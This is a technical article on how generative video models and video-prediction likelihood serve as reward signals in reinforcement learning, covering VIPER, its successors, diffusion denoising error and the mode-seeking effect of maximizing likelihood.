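# Generative video models and video prediction likelihood as reward signals

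## What is a generative video reward?

A generative reward is a reinforcement learning signal that comes from a model trained to generate images, videos or state sequences. The model first learns from recordings of a behavior. The agent then practices by trial and error, and a score from the model replaces the reward function that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. Most work so far concerns robots, simulated bodies and video games.

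In one test task from *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm must close a drawer. Suppose someone has filmed another arm doing this fifty times. The films show that arm approach, touch the drawer front and push until the drawer is shut, but they don't show the commands sent to its motors. The new arm has to find its own commands to get the same result.

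### Learning from recordings without actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The state $s$ describes the situation (the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the drawer, or just a camera image), and the action $a$ is a set of motor commands. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards,

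$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1 and makes early reward count for more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the sum.

The obvious reward for the drawer is 1 when it shuts and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, so an untrained arm moving at random may go a very long time without earning it. An engineer can write a denser reward that gives points for moving the gripper toward the drawer, but then an arm that hovers beside the drawer also collects points. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that writing rewards by hand is laborious and often has unwanted results.

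Imitation learning replaces the hand-written reward with demonstrations. If the demonstrations include actions, the simplest method is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action from each state. It is fragile because one small error can put the robot in a state that no demonstration covers, where the policy has no data to guide it and the errors grow. It also needs recorded actions, which the largest collections of demonstrations lack. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, point to online videos of people performing tasks. Even recorded actions may be of little use to a robot with a different body. For example, a robot with a low speed limit cannot copy the actions of a faster one (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*).

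Imitation from observation (or learning from observation) is the problem of learning from demonstrations that contain only states. When those states are images, each demonstration is a demonstration video, which shows the desired behavior but doesn't record the actions taken. One approach is to infer the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two consecutive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. Behavioral cloning can then use the predicted actions. The model needs examples of actions from situations like the demonstrator's, however, and Huang and colleagues see no efficient way to collect them. In the drawer example, this would require data on contact and pushing from an arm that doesn't yet push drawers.

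The other way is to let the arm act, film what happens and score the video. Nobody has to recover the demonstrator's actions, because the arm tries its own and reinforcement learning keeps the ones that score well. However, the arm needs a great deal of practice, and what it learns depends heavily on the score.

### Video as a sequence of tokens

An autoregressive video model predicts each piece of a video from the pieces before it. Pixels are awkward to use as pieces because there are so many of them and neighboring ones are nearly identical. *VideoGPT* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2021) therefore works in two stages, the first of which compresses the video.

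The first stage trains a vector-quantized autoencoder. An encoder turns a clip into a grid of vectors, then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. These numbers are called tokens. A decoder turns the tokens back into video, and training makes the reconstruction more like the original. For clips of a robot arm pushing objects, the encoder halves height, width and duration, so 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels become 8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 tokens, each with 1,024 possible values. The second stage trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each token from the earlier ones.

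Such a model gives a probability to any video, including one that it did not generate. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and for a video of frames $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it splits into a sum:

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the arm has touched the drawer, and the model gives probability 0.5 to the next frame and 0.1 to the frame after that. Together the two frames have probability 0.05, or in natural logarithms, −0.7 + −2.3 = −3.0. Values closer to zero mean the frames are more likely. Actual values are far lower because each frame contains many tokens (64 tokens at probability 0.5 each already give −44), so a single value is hard to interpret without comparing it with others from the same model. The sum has one term per frame, which matters for reinforcement learning because the likelihood can then reward the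 agent at every step, without waiting for the drawer to shut.

Escontrela and colleagues approximate the probability of a frame with the probability of its codes. Computing the exact probability would require a sum over every combination of codes that could have produced the frame, which is infeasible.

### Diffusion models and denoising error

Video generation has since moved mostly to diffusion and its close relative, flow matching. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe them as the dominant architecture for photorealistic, controllable video. Current systems usually run diffusion on compressed frames to save computation.

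A diffusion model learns to undo damage. In the standard version, from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training takes a clean sample $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

As the step $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0, so $x_t$ is almost pure noise at late steps. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes $x_t$ as input and predicts the noise in it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise, over 1,000 steps in the original design.

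The denoising error is the squared difference between the noise added to a frame and the noise the network predicts, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$. Suppose the noise on three pixels was 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2. For a frame much like the training videos, the network might predict 0.4, −0.8 and 0.2, an error of 0.05. For a frame with the drawer in midair, it might predict −0.1, −0.2 and 0.9, an error of 1.49. To separate noise from picture, the network relies on what it learned about how pictures look, so a low error suggests a likely sample.

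The link to likelihood is more than intuition. The exact probability of $x_0$ would require an integral over every noisy path that could end there, and nobody can compute it. Training works instead with the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. Because each step adds or removes Gaussian noise, most terms of the bound compare two Gaussian distributions, and each comparison reduces to a denoising error times a weight:

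$$\log p(x_0) \;\geq\; -\sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2 + \text{smaller terms}.$$

Ho and colleagues dropped the likelihood bound's weights to improve image quality, and later losses used other weights. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) shows that the common losses and the true bound are the same integral over noise levels with different weights. The true bound weights all noise levels equally when noise is measured by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. If a loss's weight never decreases as noise increases, the loss is still a likelihood bound, but for copies of the data with noise added. A standard flow-matching loss meets this condition, but the widely used noise-prediction loss with a "cosine" noise schedule does not.

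The denoising error only approximates a bound on the log-likelihood, and the estimate is noisy. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai et al., 2023) uses the error to decide which of several captions best fits an image, and reports that the error for one caption varies widely with the random noise drawn. It therefore reuses the same draws for every caption and looks only at the differences between their errors, which vary much less. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) offers theoretical support for using the bound this way.

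The bound is harder to use as a reward than in that classifier. The classifier compares captions for a single image, so any part of the bound that depends only on the image cancels out. An agent produces a different image at each step, so those parts remain in the reward. For example, a plain frame may be easier to denoise than a cluttered one for reasons unrelated to drawers. The choice of noise levels also matters. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) measures across the whole range for most purposes but uses only the noisiest fifth for questions about an object's attributes.

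### Entropy and KL divergence

Likelihood scores one outcome. Two further quantities describe whole distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, as the average of minus the log-probability:

$$H(q) = -\sum_x q(x) \log q(x).$$

Suppose a robot arm can close the drawer by pushing its front or gripping its handle. If it does each half the time, the entropy of its choice is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it pushes nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.33, and if it always pushes, the entropy is zero. Conditional entropy is the same measure applied to a model's predictions of the next frame, given the frames before it. It is high while the arm is still away from the drawer and could use either method, and it drops once the gripper is on the drawer front and every demonstration continues the same way.

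The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the demonstrators, $p$, push half the time and the agent, $q$, pushes nine times in ten, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence depends on their order.

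The same 0.37 is, up to rounding, the cross-entropy of 0.69 minus the agent's own entropy of 0.33. The cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the demonstrators' distribution gives to the agent's behavior. An agent can therefore get closer to the demonstrators by doing things they were likely to do, or by keeping its own behavior varied.

### Discriminators, progress estimates and exploration bonuses

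Adversarial imitation learning is an alternative to generative rewards. It trains a discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and rewards the agent when its attempts are hard to distinguish from demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known form. In each training iteration, the agent acts and stores its attempts, the discriminator takes a training step on the stored attempts and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a step toward higher reward. If $D$ is the probability that a sample came from the demonstrations, a common reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, which is 0.11 at $D = 0.1$ and 2.30 at $D = 0.9$. (The original paper labels the classes the other way round, so its $D$ is high for the agent's data.) Burnwal and colleagues show that the output of an optimal discriminator also gives the ratio of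 the two densities. At $D = 0.8$, the sample is four times as common among the demonstrations as among the attempts, and the logarithm of that ratio, 1.39, can also serve as a reward. Unlike a frozen video model, the discriminator keeps changing as the agent learns.

The original GAIL compares pairs of state and action. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a version for demonstrations without actions, which compares pairs of consecutive states. Peng and colleagues built it for animated characters, and the agent receives a weighted sum of two rewards. A task reward specifies what the character should do, such as reaching a target, and a style reward from the discriminator specifies how it should move. The discriminator is trained to give a score $d$ of 1 to recorded motion and −1 to the character's own, and the style reward is $\max[0,\, 1 - 0.25(d-1)^2]$,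 which ranges from 0 to 1. The style reward does not compare the character with any particular clip, unlike a tracking reward, which is higher when the agent stays close to a specific reference motion, object path or image sequence. AMP is a common baseline for generative rewards, but the set-up can differ a good deal from the original. Escontrela and colleagues run variants of it on raw pixels with no task reward, whereas Peng and colleagues gave their discriminator joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet.

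A progress reward comes from a model that estimates how close the task is to completion in a given scene. When the task is to close a drawer, a drawer two-thirds shut should score higher than one a third shut, however the robot arm got it there.

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states that are new to the agent or hard for it to predict. It doesn't measure progress on the task, so it is normally added to another reward. Random network distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and frozen, on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the trained network's error, which is higher on unfamiliar states. Plan2Explore trains several models to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree, which they do most where the agent has little experience. The agent also uses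 a learned model of the environment to plan toward such states before it has visited them. An exploration bonus can keep the arm from settling on the first mediocre routine that earns a steady score.

### What each generative reward pays for

The families of generative reward differ in the quantity that they turn into payment:

- A likelihood reward, as in VIPER, the method of Escontrela and colleagues, is the log-probability that a video model gives to the frame the agent actually produced, given the frames before it.
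- Under a conditional-entropy reward, the agent earns more when the model's predictions of the next frame are less spread out.
- Text-conditioned rewards pay for frames that fit a written description, judged by how the description changes a diffusion model's prediction of the added noise.
- A diffusion discriminator, the design of Huang and colleagues, computes one denoising error under the label "expert" and another under the label "agent", and the reward depends on the gap between them.
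- Diffusion models can also act as density estimators without any classifier, in which case the agent earns reward for bringing the states it visits closer to the demonstrators' distribution.
- Rewards from generated videos pay for closeness to something a video model has produced, as in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a pretrained model supplies goals both for whole videos and for single frames.

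## How does a video model's prediction likelihood become a reward?

VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards) turns a video model into a reward in the most direct way, by using the log-likelihood the model assigns to the agent's own frames as the reward. Escontrela and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS 2023, and later work on generative rewards often uses it as a baseline.

### Training the video model

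For the drawer task, the model would train on the fifty films of another arm closing the drawer. The films have to show good behavior, because the model learns to predict a clumsy push as readily as a skilled one.

VIPER first turns video frames into tokens with a VQ-GAN, a vector-quantized autoencoder like the one in VideoGPT, plus a discriminator that encourages sharp reconstructions. VideoGPT's encoder also compresses time, but VIPER's encodes each frame separately, so every frame has its own tokens and can receive its own reward. In the visually simplest environments, an image of 64 by 64 pixels becomes a grid of 8 by 8 tokens, while busier scenes need a grid of 16 by 16.

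A VideoGPT-style transformer then learns to predict each token from the tokens in earlier frames and the preceding tokens in the same frame. One transformer covers a suite of tasks, and a label identifies the task in each video. Without the label, an agent learning to walk could earn a good score for running.

Both networks are then frozen, so a given clip earns the same reward throughout the agent's training. The drawback is that the model never trains on the agent's failures. If the agent produces an odd sequence of frames to which the model assigns a high likelihood, nothing in the method corrects the score.

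### Scoring the agent's frames

When the agent takes action $a_t$ and the camera returns frame $x_{t+1}$, the reward is

$$r_t = \ln p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}},$$

where $k$ is the number of recent frames in the context. The first term is the likelihood reward. The second is an exploration bonus with weight $\beta$, which keeps the agent's behavior varied. The action doesn't appear in the formula, which is why videos without actions are enough.

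Suppose a frame has 64 tokens, of which 60 show the table and the wall and four show the gripper. The background hardly changes, so the model might give each of its tokens a probability of 0.99, and together they add −0.6 to the reward. If the gripper moves toward the drawer as the experts' did, its four tokens might get 0.5 each, and the total reward is −3.4. If it swings away, they might get 0.01 each, and the reward falls to −19.0, with almost all of the difference coming from those four tokens.

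The formula refers to frames, but VIPER scores only the combination of tokens that the encoder assigns to each frame, because there are far too many combinations to sum over. Even with a small codebook of 256 entries, 64 tokens have 256⁶⁴ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Scoring tokens means that the reward does not distinguish between frames with the same tokens. If the codebook is too coarse to register that a drawer is still open by a few millimeters, closing it fully does not increase the reward.

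The context is a sliding window to limit computation. With the full history as context, the rewards of an episode would add up to the log-likelihood of the whole video, by the sum in the previous section. However, a transformer compares every token with every earlier one. At 64 tokens per frame, a 500-frame episode has 32,000 tokens and a 16-frame window has 1,024, so the full episode requires nearly a thousand times as many comparisons. VIPER's models for control tasks and Atari train on 16 frames at a time.

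From here on, reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. Most of the experiments use DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment from the agent's experience and trains the agent in simulations from that model. This model learns to predict the effects of the agent's actions. It is separate from the frozen video model, which predicts how experts' videos continue without any information about actions.

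### Results on 28 tasks

In 2023, Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 tasks from DeepMind Control (simulated bodies that balance, swing, walk or run), seven Atari games and six tasks from RLBench, where a simulated robot arm works at a table. The agents learned from images and never received the task reward.

To make the expert videos for the control tasks and Atari games, Escontrela and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on the true reward, recorded 1,000 episodes per task, and kept the best 50 for control and the best 100 for Atari. For RLBench, a motion planner with access to the simulator's full state produced the demonstrations. So for every task, someone had already written a reward function or given a planner exact positions, which is the work VIPER was supposed to make unnecessary. The experiments are still a fair test of whether likelihood can recover a useful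 reward from good videos. They don't show how well the method handles ordinary footage of mixed quality, since the control experiments used only the top 5% of episodes from agents that were already competent.

On the control tasks, VIPER came close to the agent trained on the task reward. It also approached that agent's scores on Atari once the scoreboard was hidden from the video model. Its aggregate score was higher than AMP's on each suite. The AMP variants also learned from raw pixels without a task reward, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AMP performs in its original setting.

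On RLBench, an agent trained with VIPER's reward outperformed one trained with the task reward. The task reward is sparse, and success takes a long series of correct actions, whereas VIPER gives a reward at every step. The result shows how much a dense reward helps, but the VIPER agent also had more information, since its reward was learned from demonstrations of the solution and the task-reward agent had to discover the solution alone.

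### An arm and a task that never appeared together

A likelihood reward would be more useful if it also worked for behavior that nobody had demonstrated. Escontrela and colleagues tried a limited version of this in 2023. They trained one video model on 23 RLBench tasks performed by a Sawyer arm and 30 performed by a Franka arm, with 20 tasks in common. There were thus 33 different tasks, so the videos covered 53 of the 66 possible pairs of arm and task.

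The model generated plausible video of an arm doing a task that the training videos never showed that arm doing. An agent trained with the model's likelihoods as reward then learned the task, although no expert video of that arm performing it existed. The model had evidently combined what it learned about the arm with what it learned about the task. But the training videos showed the arm and the task separately, in the same simulator, and the reinforcement learning result covers only one such pair. A new object or a new kind of motion would be a harder test.

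### Context length and MaskGIT

In an ablation on the control tasks, video models with longer contexts gave better results. A single frame shows a body's position but not its speed or direction, so a model with little history may assign about the same likelihood to a leg swinging backward as to one swinging forward. If the model had no earlier frames, the agent could earn a high reward by finding the most likely pose and holding it.

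The second ablation replaced the VideoGPT-style transformer with MaskGIT, which predicts many missing tokens in parallel. It did substantially worse, and Escontrela and colleagues suspect that parallel prediction biases the likelihoods. For example, suppose the gripper covers two neighboring tokens and moves as a whole, with equal probability of going left or right. A model that predicts one token at a time gives each direction a probability of 0.5 for the first token, then predicts the second with near certainty. Each of the two possible frames gets about 0.5, and frames where the two halves of the gripper move in opposite directions get almost zero. A model that predicts both tokens independently gives all four combinations 0.25, including the two impossible ones. Scoring the tokens over several passes would reduce the bias, but it makes the reward about eight times slower to compute.

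### Demonstrators that look different from the agent

VIPER assumes that the agent looks like the expert. If the expert's arm is orange and the agent's is gray, even a perfect copy of the motion produces frames unlike any in the training videos. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XIPER, which keeps VIPER's reward but first uses a network to redraw each of the agent's frames in the expert's appearance. The frozen video model then scores each redrawn frame given the redrawn frames before it.

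There are no matching pairs of frames from the two bodies, so the translator learns from two unpaired collections, using a method based on optimal transport. The method looks for a mapping that makes one collection resemble the other while changing each image as little as possible. Both collections show random movements. If the target collection showed expert movements instead, the translator could learn to redraw a fallen robot as a running one, and the reward would be high whatever the agent did.

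Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight control tasks in which only the color changed and three in which the agent's body was thicker than the expert's, with three runs per task. XIPER had the best final score on most of the tasks. The original VIPER performed reasonably well when the color changed, but its performance dropped sharply when the body changed. Two adversarial methods did poorly on both sets, even though Yang and colleagues rebuilt them on DreamerV3, so AMP's weakness in the 2023 comparison was probably not caused by one particular implementation.

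The translator also adds a new way for the reward to fail. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained worse versions of it and measured their quality with FID, a standard distance between two sets of images. A moderately bad translator was good enough for running and similar tasks. But when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a small loss of image quality caused complete failure, presumably because a pole drawn slightly off its true angle receives the wrong reward.

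They also tested the reward on a real Lynx robot arm, using expert videos only from simulation. The computed rewards rose and fell with the true ones on recorded episodes in which the arm moved at random. They did not train a policy on these rewards, so the test doesn't yet show what a real robot would learn from them.

### VIPER as a baseline in 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for VIPER in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. Their method, DiTaR, also scores how well a frame fits a learned model of video. For comparison, they retrained VIPER on 12 tasks from MetaWorld and four from ManiSkill, two collections of simulated manipulation tasks. All the agents received the benchmark's sparse reward and an exploration bonus, with the learned reward added to these. For a real Franka arm, they instead used the learned rewards to label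 150 recorded demonstrations, then trained a policy on those recordings alone.

| Learned reward | MetaWorld success | ManiSkill success | Real robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | not reported |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReWiND, a progress reward | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

In simulation, adding VIPER's reward to the success signal gave worse results on average than using the success signal alone, though VIPER did well on some tasks and badly on others. VIPER was designed to provide the main reward, and when it supplements a success signal, it can drown that signal out. This experiment also used a different learning algorithm from the original VIPER work. The DiTaR model was trained on far more video, from several large robot datasets, whereas VIPER was trained only on expert videos of the test tasks. Even so, the result is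 evidence against the idea that adding a likelihood reward is harmless.

Part of the trouble may be that the likelihood also responds to lighting and camera position. Li and colleagues took expert videos from MetaWorld and changed the lighting or the camera position but not the robot's actions. Strong lighting changes altered VIPER's reward by 49.7%, and moving the camera altered it by 44.6%. On real videos the figures were 29.5% and 10.2%. The drawer example shows why. If different light lowers the probability of each of the 60 background tokens from 0.99 to 0.8, the reward drops by 12.8, nearly as much as the 15.6 it loses when the gripper swings the wrong way. VIPER's reward did fall by about 10% when a video's frames were locally shuffled, and on real videos it was more sensitive to frame order than DiTaR.

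DiTaR changes the likelihood recipe in two places. It starts from the frozen encoder of Wan, a large open video generator, and trains a small second encoder to keep only the part of the video that a written instruction would help to predict. A flow model then learns how this compact description changes over time. Its prediction error $e_t$, measured much like a denoising error, gives a score $\phi_t = \exp(-e_t)$, and the reward is the change in the score:

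$$r_t = \phi_t - \phi_{t-\Delta t}.$$

If the score goes from 0.30 to 0.45 and then to 0.40, the agent receives a reward of 0.15 and then −0.05. An agent that stays in a predictable situation gets no further reward, whereas under VIPER it would get the same reward at every step. Removing the compact description lowered success on MetaWorld from 94.3% to 67.2%, and using the score itself as the reward, instead of its change, slowed learning on several tasks.

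### Larger pretrained video models

Escontrela and colleagues expected their approach to benefit from progress in generative modeling. Video generators have improved greatly since 2023, but little published work uses the likelihood of a large pretrained one as a reward. XIPER still trains a small VideoGPT on 50 episodes per task, and DiTaR uses only Wan's encoder.

Unlike VideoGPT, diffusion and flow-matching models do not provide a probability for each token, which makes their likelihood harder to compute. *ReWorld* (2026) explains why computing the exact log-likelihood of a video is infeasible for flow models. These models turn noise into a video by moving it along a path, and the calculation must add up how much the model stretches or squeezes the surrounding space along the whole path. The computation needed at each step grows with the square of the number of dimensions, which is too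 much for video. *ReWorld* therefore uses the denoising error as a proxy, though to train a video generator rather than an agent.

Speed is another likely reason. The XIPER agents trained for 10 million steps, and each step needs a reward. If a large model took one second to score a frame, scoring alone would take 116 days on one machine. Mei and colleagues list the computation needed to run video models among the main obstacles to using them in robotics.

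The closest thing to a direct test at larger scale had a discouraging result. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model on successful behavior from EgoDex, a collection of first-person videos of people handling objects, and Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings. Given recent frames and an instruction, the model predicts the visual features of the scene half a second later. The Dream2Reward score compares the direction and size of the actual change with those of the predicted change. To test whether the model's denoising error would have worked as well, Zhang and colleagues scored 400 real-robot episodes (234 successful and 166 failed) both ways.

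Zhang and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a coin flip. The comparison of changes reached 0.95. Denoising error reached 0.458, and only 0.273 when computed within each task and then averaged, which means that a failure usually outscored a success. The test set may exaggerate how poorly denoising error performs. All the failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, so the error may partly reflect how smoothly a policy moves compared with a person. No one trained an agent on the denoising error, either. But both methods used the same network with the same training, so denoising error's low score can't be explained by a lack of information in the model.

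Prediction error from a large pretrained model has had more success as a reward for video generators. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from large amounts of video to predict abstract features of a clip's hidden parts instead of their pixels. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) uses the model's surprise, the mismatch between predicted and actual features, to steer the generator MAGI-1 as it produces a clip, and keeps the clip with the lowest surprise out of 16. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) slides a window along the generated video and measures surprise at each position, much as VIPER does with likelihood. According to *PhysForce* (2026), such rewards improve both benchmark scores for physical accuracy and people's judgments of plausibility.

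*PhysForce* goes further and uses the error to train an interactive video model. Its reward counts only the regions where something relevant changes, because a still background is easy to predict and would otherwise dominate the score. A separate gate rejects clips that are static, too agitated or visually degraded. These precautions matter for agents too, because an agent rewarded for predictability can score well by doing very little. However, the reward in this line of work measures only whether a video obeys physics, so a video of a robot arm missing the drawer can still score well.

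Most researchers who use large pretrained models in an agent's reward rely on something other than the likelihood of a frame. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (2025) uses the denoising predictions of video models trained on internet data, guided by a text description, and *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* uses a video model to generate goals for the agent to reach. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the log-probability of a word instead of a frame. It gives a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) the robot's video so far and a statement that the robot completes a given task. The reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True".

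Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, their survey of 114 reward models. They reason that a video generator's predicted frames describe what is probable or feasible, so they include a generator only if some part of it judges whether the task is fulfilled. They place VIPER in an older line of work that does not use large pretrained models.

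## Does maximizing likelihood reproduce what the demonstrators did?

Even if the video model gave each video a probability equal to how often the demonstrators produced it, an agent that maximizes the likelihood reward would not behave as they did. It would earn the most reward by always choosing the single most probable behavior, which is called mode seeking (a mode is a peak in a distribution). Distribution matching, where the agent produces each demonstrated behavior about as often as the demonstrators did, requires an extra term in the reward.

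Suppose 60% of the demonstrators close the drawer by pushing its front and 40% by gripping its handle, and treat each method as a single video. The model gives pushing a log-probability of ln 0.6 = −0.51 and gripping ln 0.4 = −0.92. An agent that copies the 60/40 split receives an average reward of −0.67, while an agent that always pushes receives −0.51. With any number of videos, always producing the most likely one maximizes expected reward, because the expected reward is a weighted average of the videos' log-probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them.

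Training pulls the agent away from the demonstrators' split even if it starts there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized agent that chooses among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If $q_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the agent's current average, then

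$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i a_i - q_j a_j.$$

At the 60/40 split, $a$ is 0.16 for pushing and −0.24 for gripping, so the right-hand side is 0.19 and pushing keeps becoming more common until gripping disappears. Sinha and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to the objective and argue that more exploration only delays it, though researchers often blame too little exploration.

A likelihood reward may favor a less common behavior if the demonstrators performed it more uniformly. Suppose the pushes follow 100 slightly different paths, each with probability 0.006, while the grips follow only ten, each with probability 0.04. The most probable single video then shows a grip, although most demonstrators push.

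### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable result of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of 1,000 × ln 0.6 = −510.8. A typical sequence has about 600 heads and 400 tails, with a log-probability of about −673.0. If an agent could choose each flip and received the log-probability as its reward, it would choose heads every time.

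Yet the probability of all heads is only about 10⁻²²², whereas the coin gives exactly 600 heads about 2.6% of the time. Any one sequence with 600 heads is far less probable than all heads, but there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ such sequences.

Videos of behavior resemble the coin flips because they combine many small variations. One demonstrator's gripper drifts to the left, and another's pauses before contact. In the most probable video, every detail takes its most likely value, and perhaps no demonstration looks like that. Escontrela and colleagues mention a similar result for images, where the most probable image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background.

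### Adding entropy to the reward

To match the demonstrators, the agent can minimize the KL divergence from its own distribution of videos, $q$, to theirs, $p$. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log q(x) - \sum_x q(x) \log p(x) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)].$$

Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the expected likelihood reward plus the entropy of the agent's behavior. An agent that always pushes has an expected reward of −0.511 and no entropy, so its divergence is 0.511. An agent that matches the split has an expected reward of −0.673 and an entropy of 0.673, so its divergence is zero.

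Solving the same equation for the likelihood gives $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q)$. Maximizing likelihood alone thus favors low entropy as well as closeness to the demonstrators, as Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) point out in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*. The target in their numerical example has a broad peak and a narrower one. Maximizing expected log-probability produced an extremely sharp spike at the target's mode, while minimizing the divergence reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

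In practice, the entropy term has an adjustable weight $\beta$, and the agent maximizes $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] + \beta H(q)$. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one video to another can help, which requires $\log p(x) - \beta \log q(x)$ to be the same for every video. It follows that

$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the agent squares the demonstrators' probabilities and rescales them, so 0.36 and 0.16 become 69% and 31%.

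| Entropy weight $\beta$ | Pushes the front | Grips the handle | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.511 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.005 |

The agent matches the demonstrators only when $\beta = 1$. With a weight of 0.5, the error in each choice is small, but the errors add up over a long video. For example, an agent that flips the weighted coin with $\beta = 0.5$ gets about 692 heads in 1,000 flips. The original coin would reach that count in about one in a billion runs.

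*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows why small weights have such large effects. If two outcomes differ in reward by $\Delta R$ and nothing else favors either, the optimal agent produces the better one $\exp(\Delta R / \beta)$ times as often, where $\beta$ is the weight. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting for language models, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better outcome about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Log-likelihoods of videos often differ by many nats, so a weight well below 1 leaves almost no variety.

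### The two directions of the divergence

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is called the reverse KL divergence. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, averages over the demonstrators' behavior instead of the agent's, so it penalizes the agent for not doing things the demonstrators did. If the agent pushes 99% of the time, the reverse divergence is 0.46 and the forward divergence is 1.18. If it always pushes, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.51, but the forward divergence becomes infinite.

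Both divergences are zero when the agent matches the demonstrators exactly, so the choice between them matters most when an exact match is impossible. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider demonstrators who steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. The agent's policy can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. Minimizing the forward divergence favors a curve that covers both sides and is centered on the tree, while minimizing the reverse divergence favors a curve on one side.

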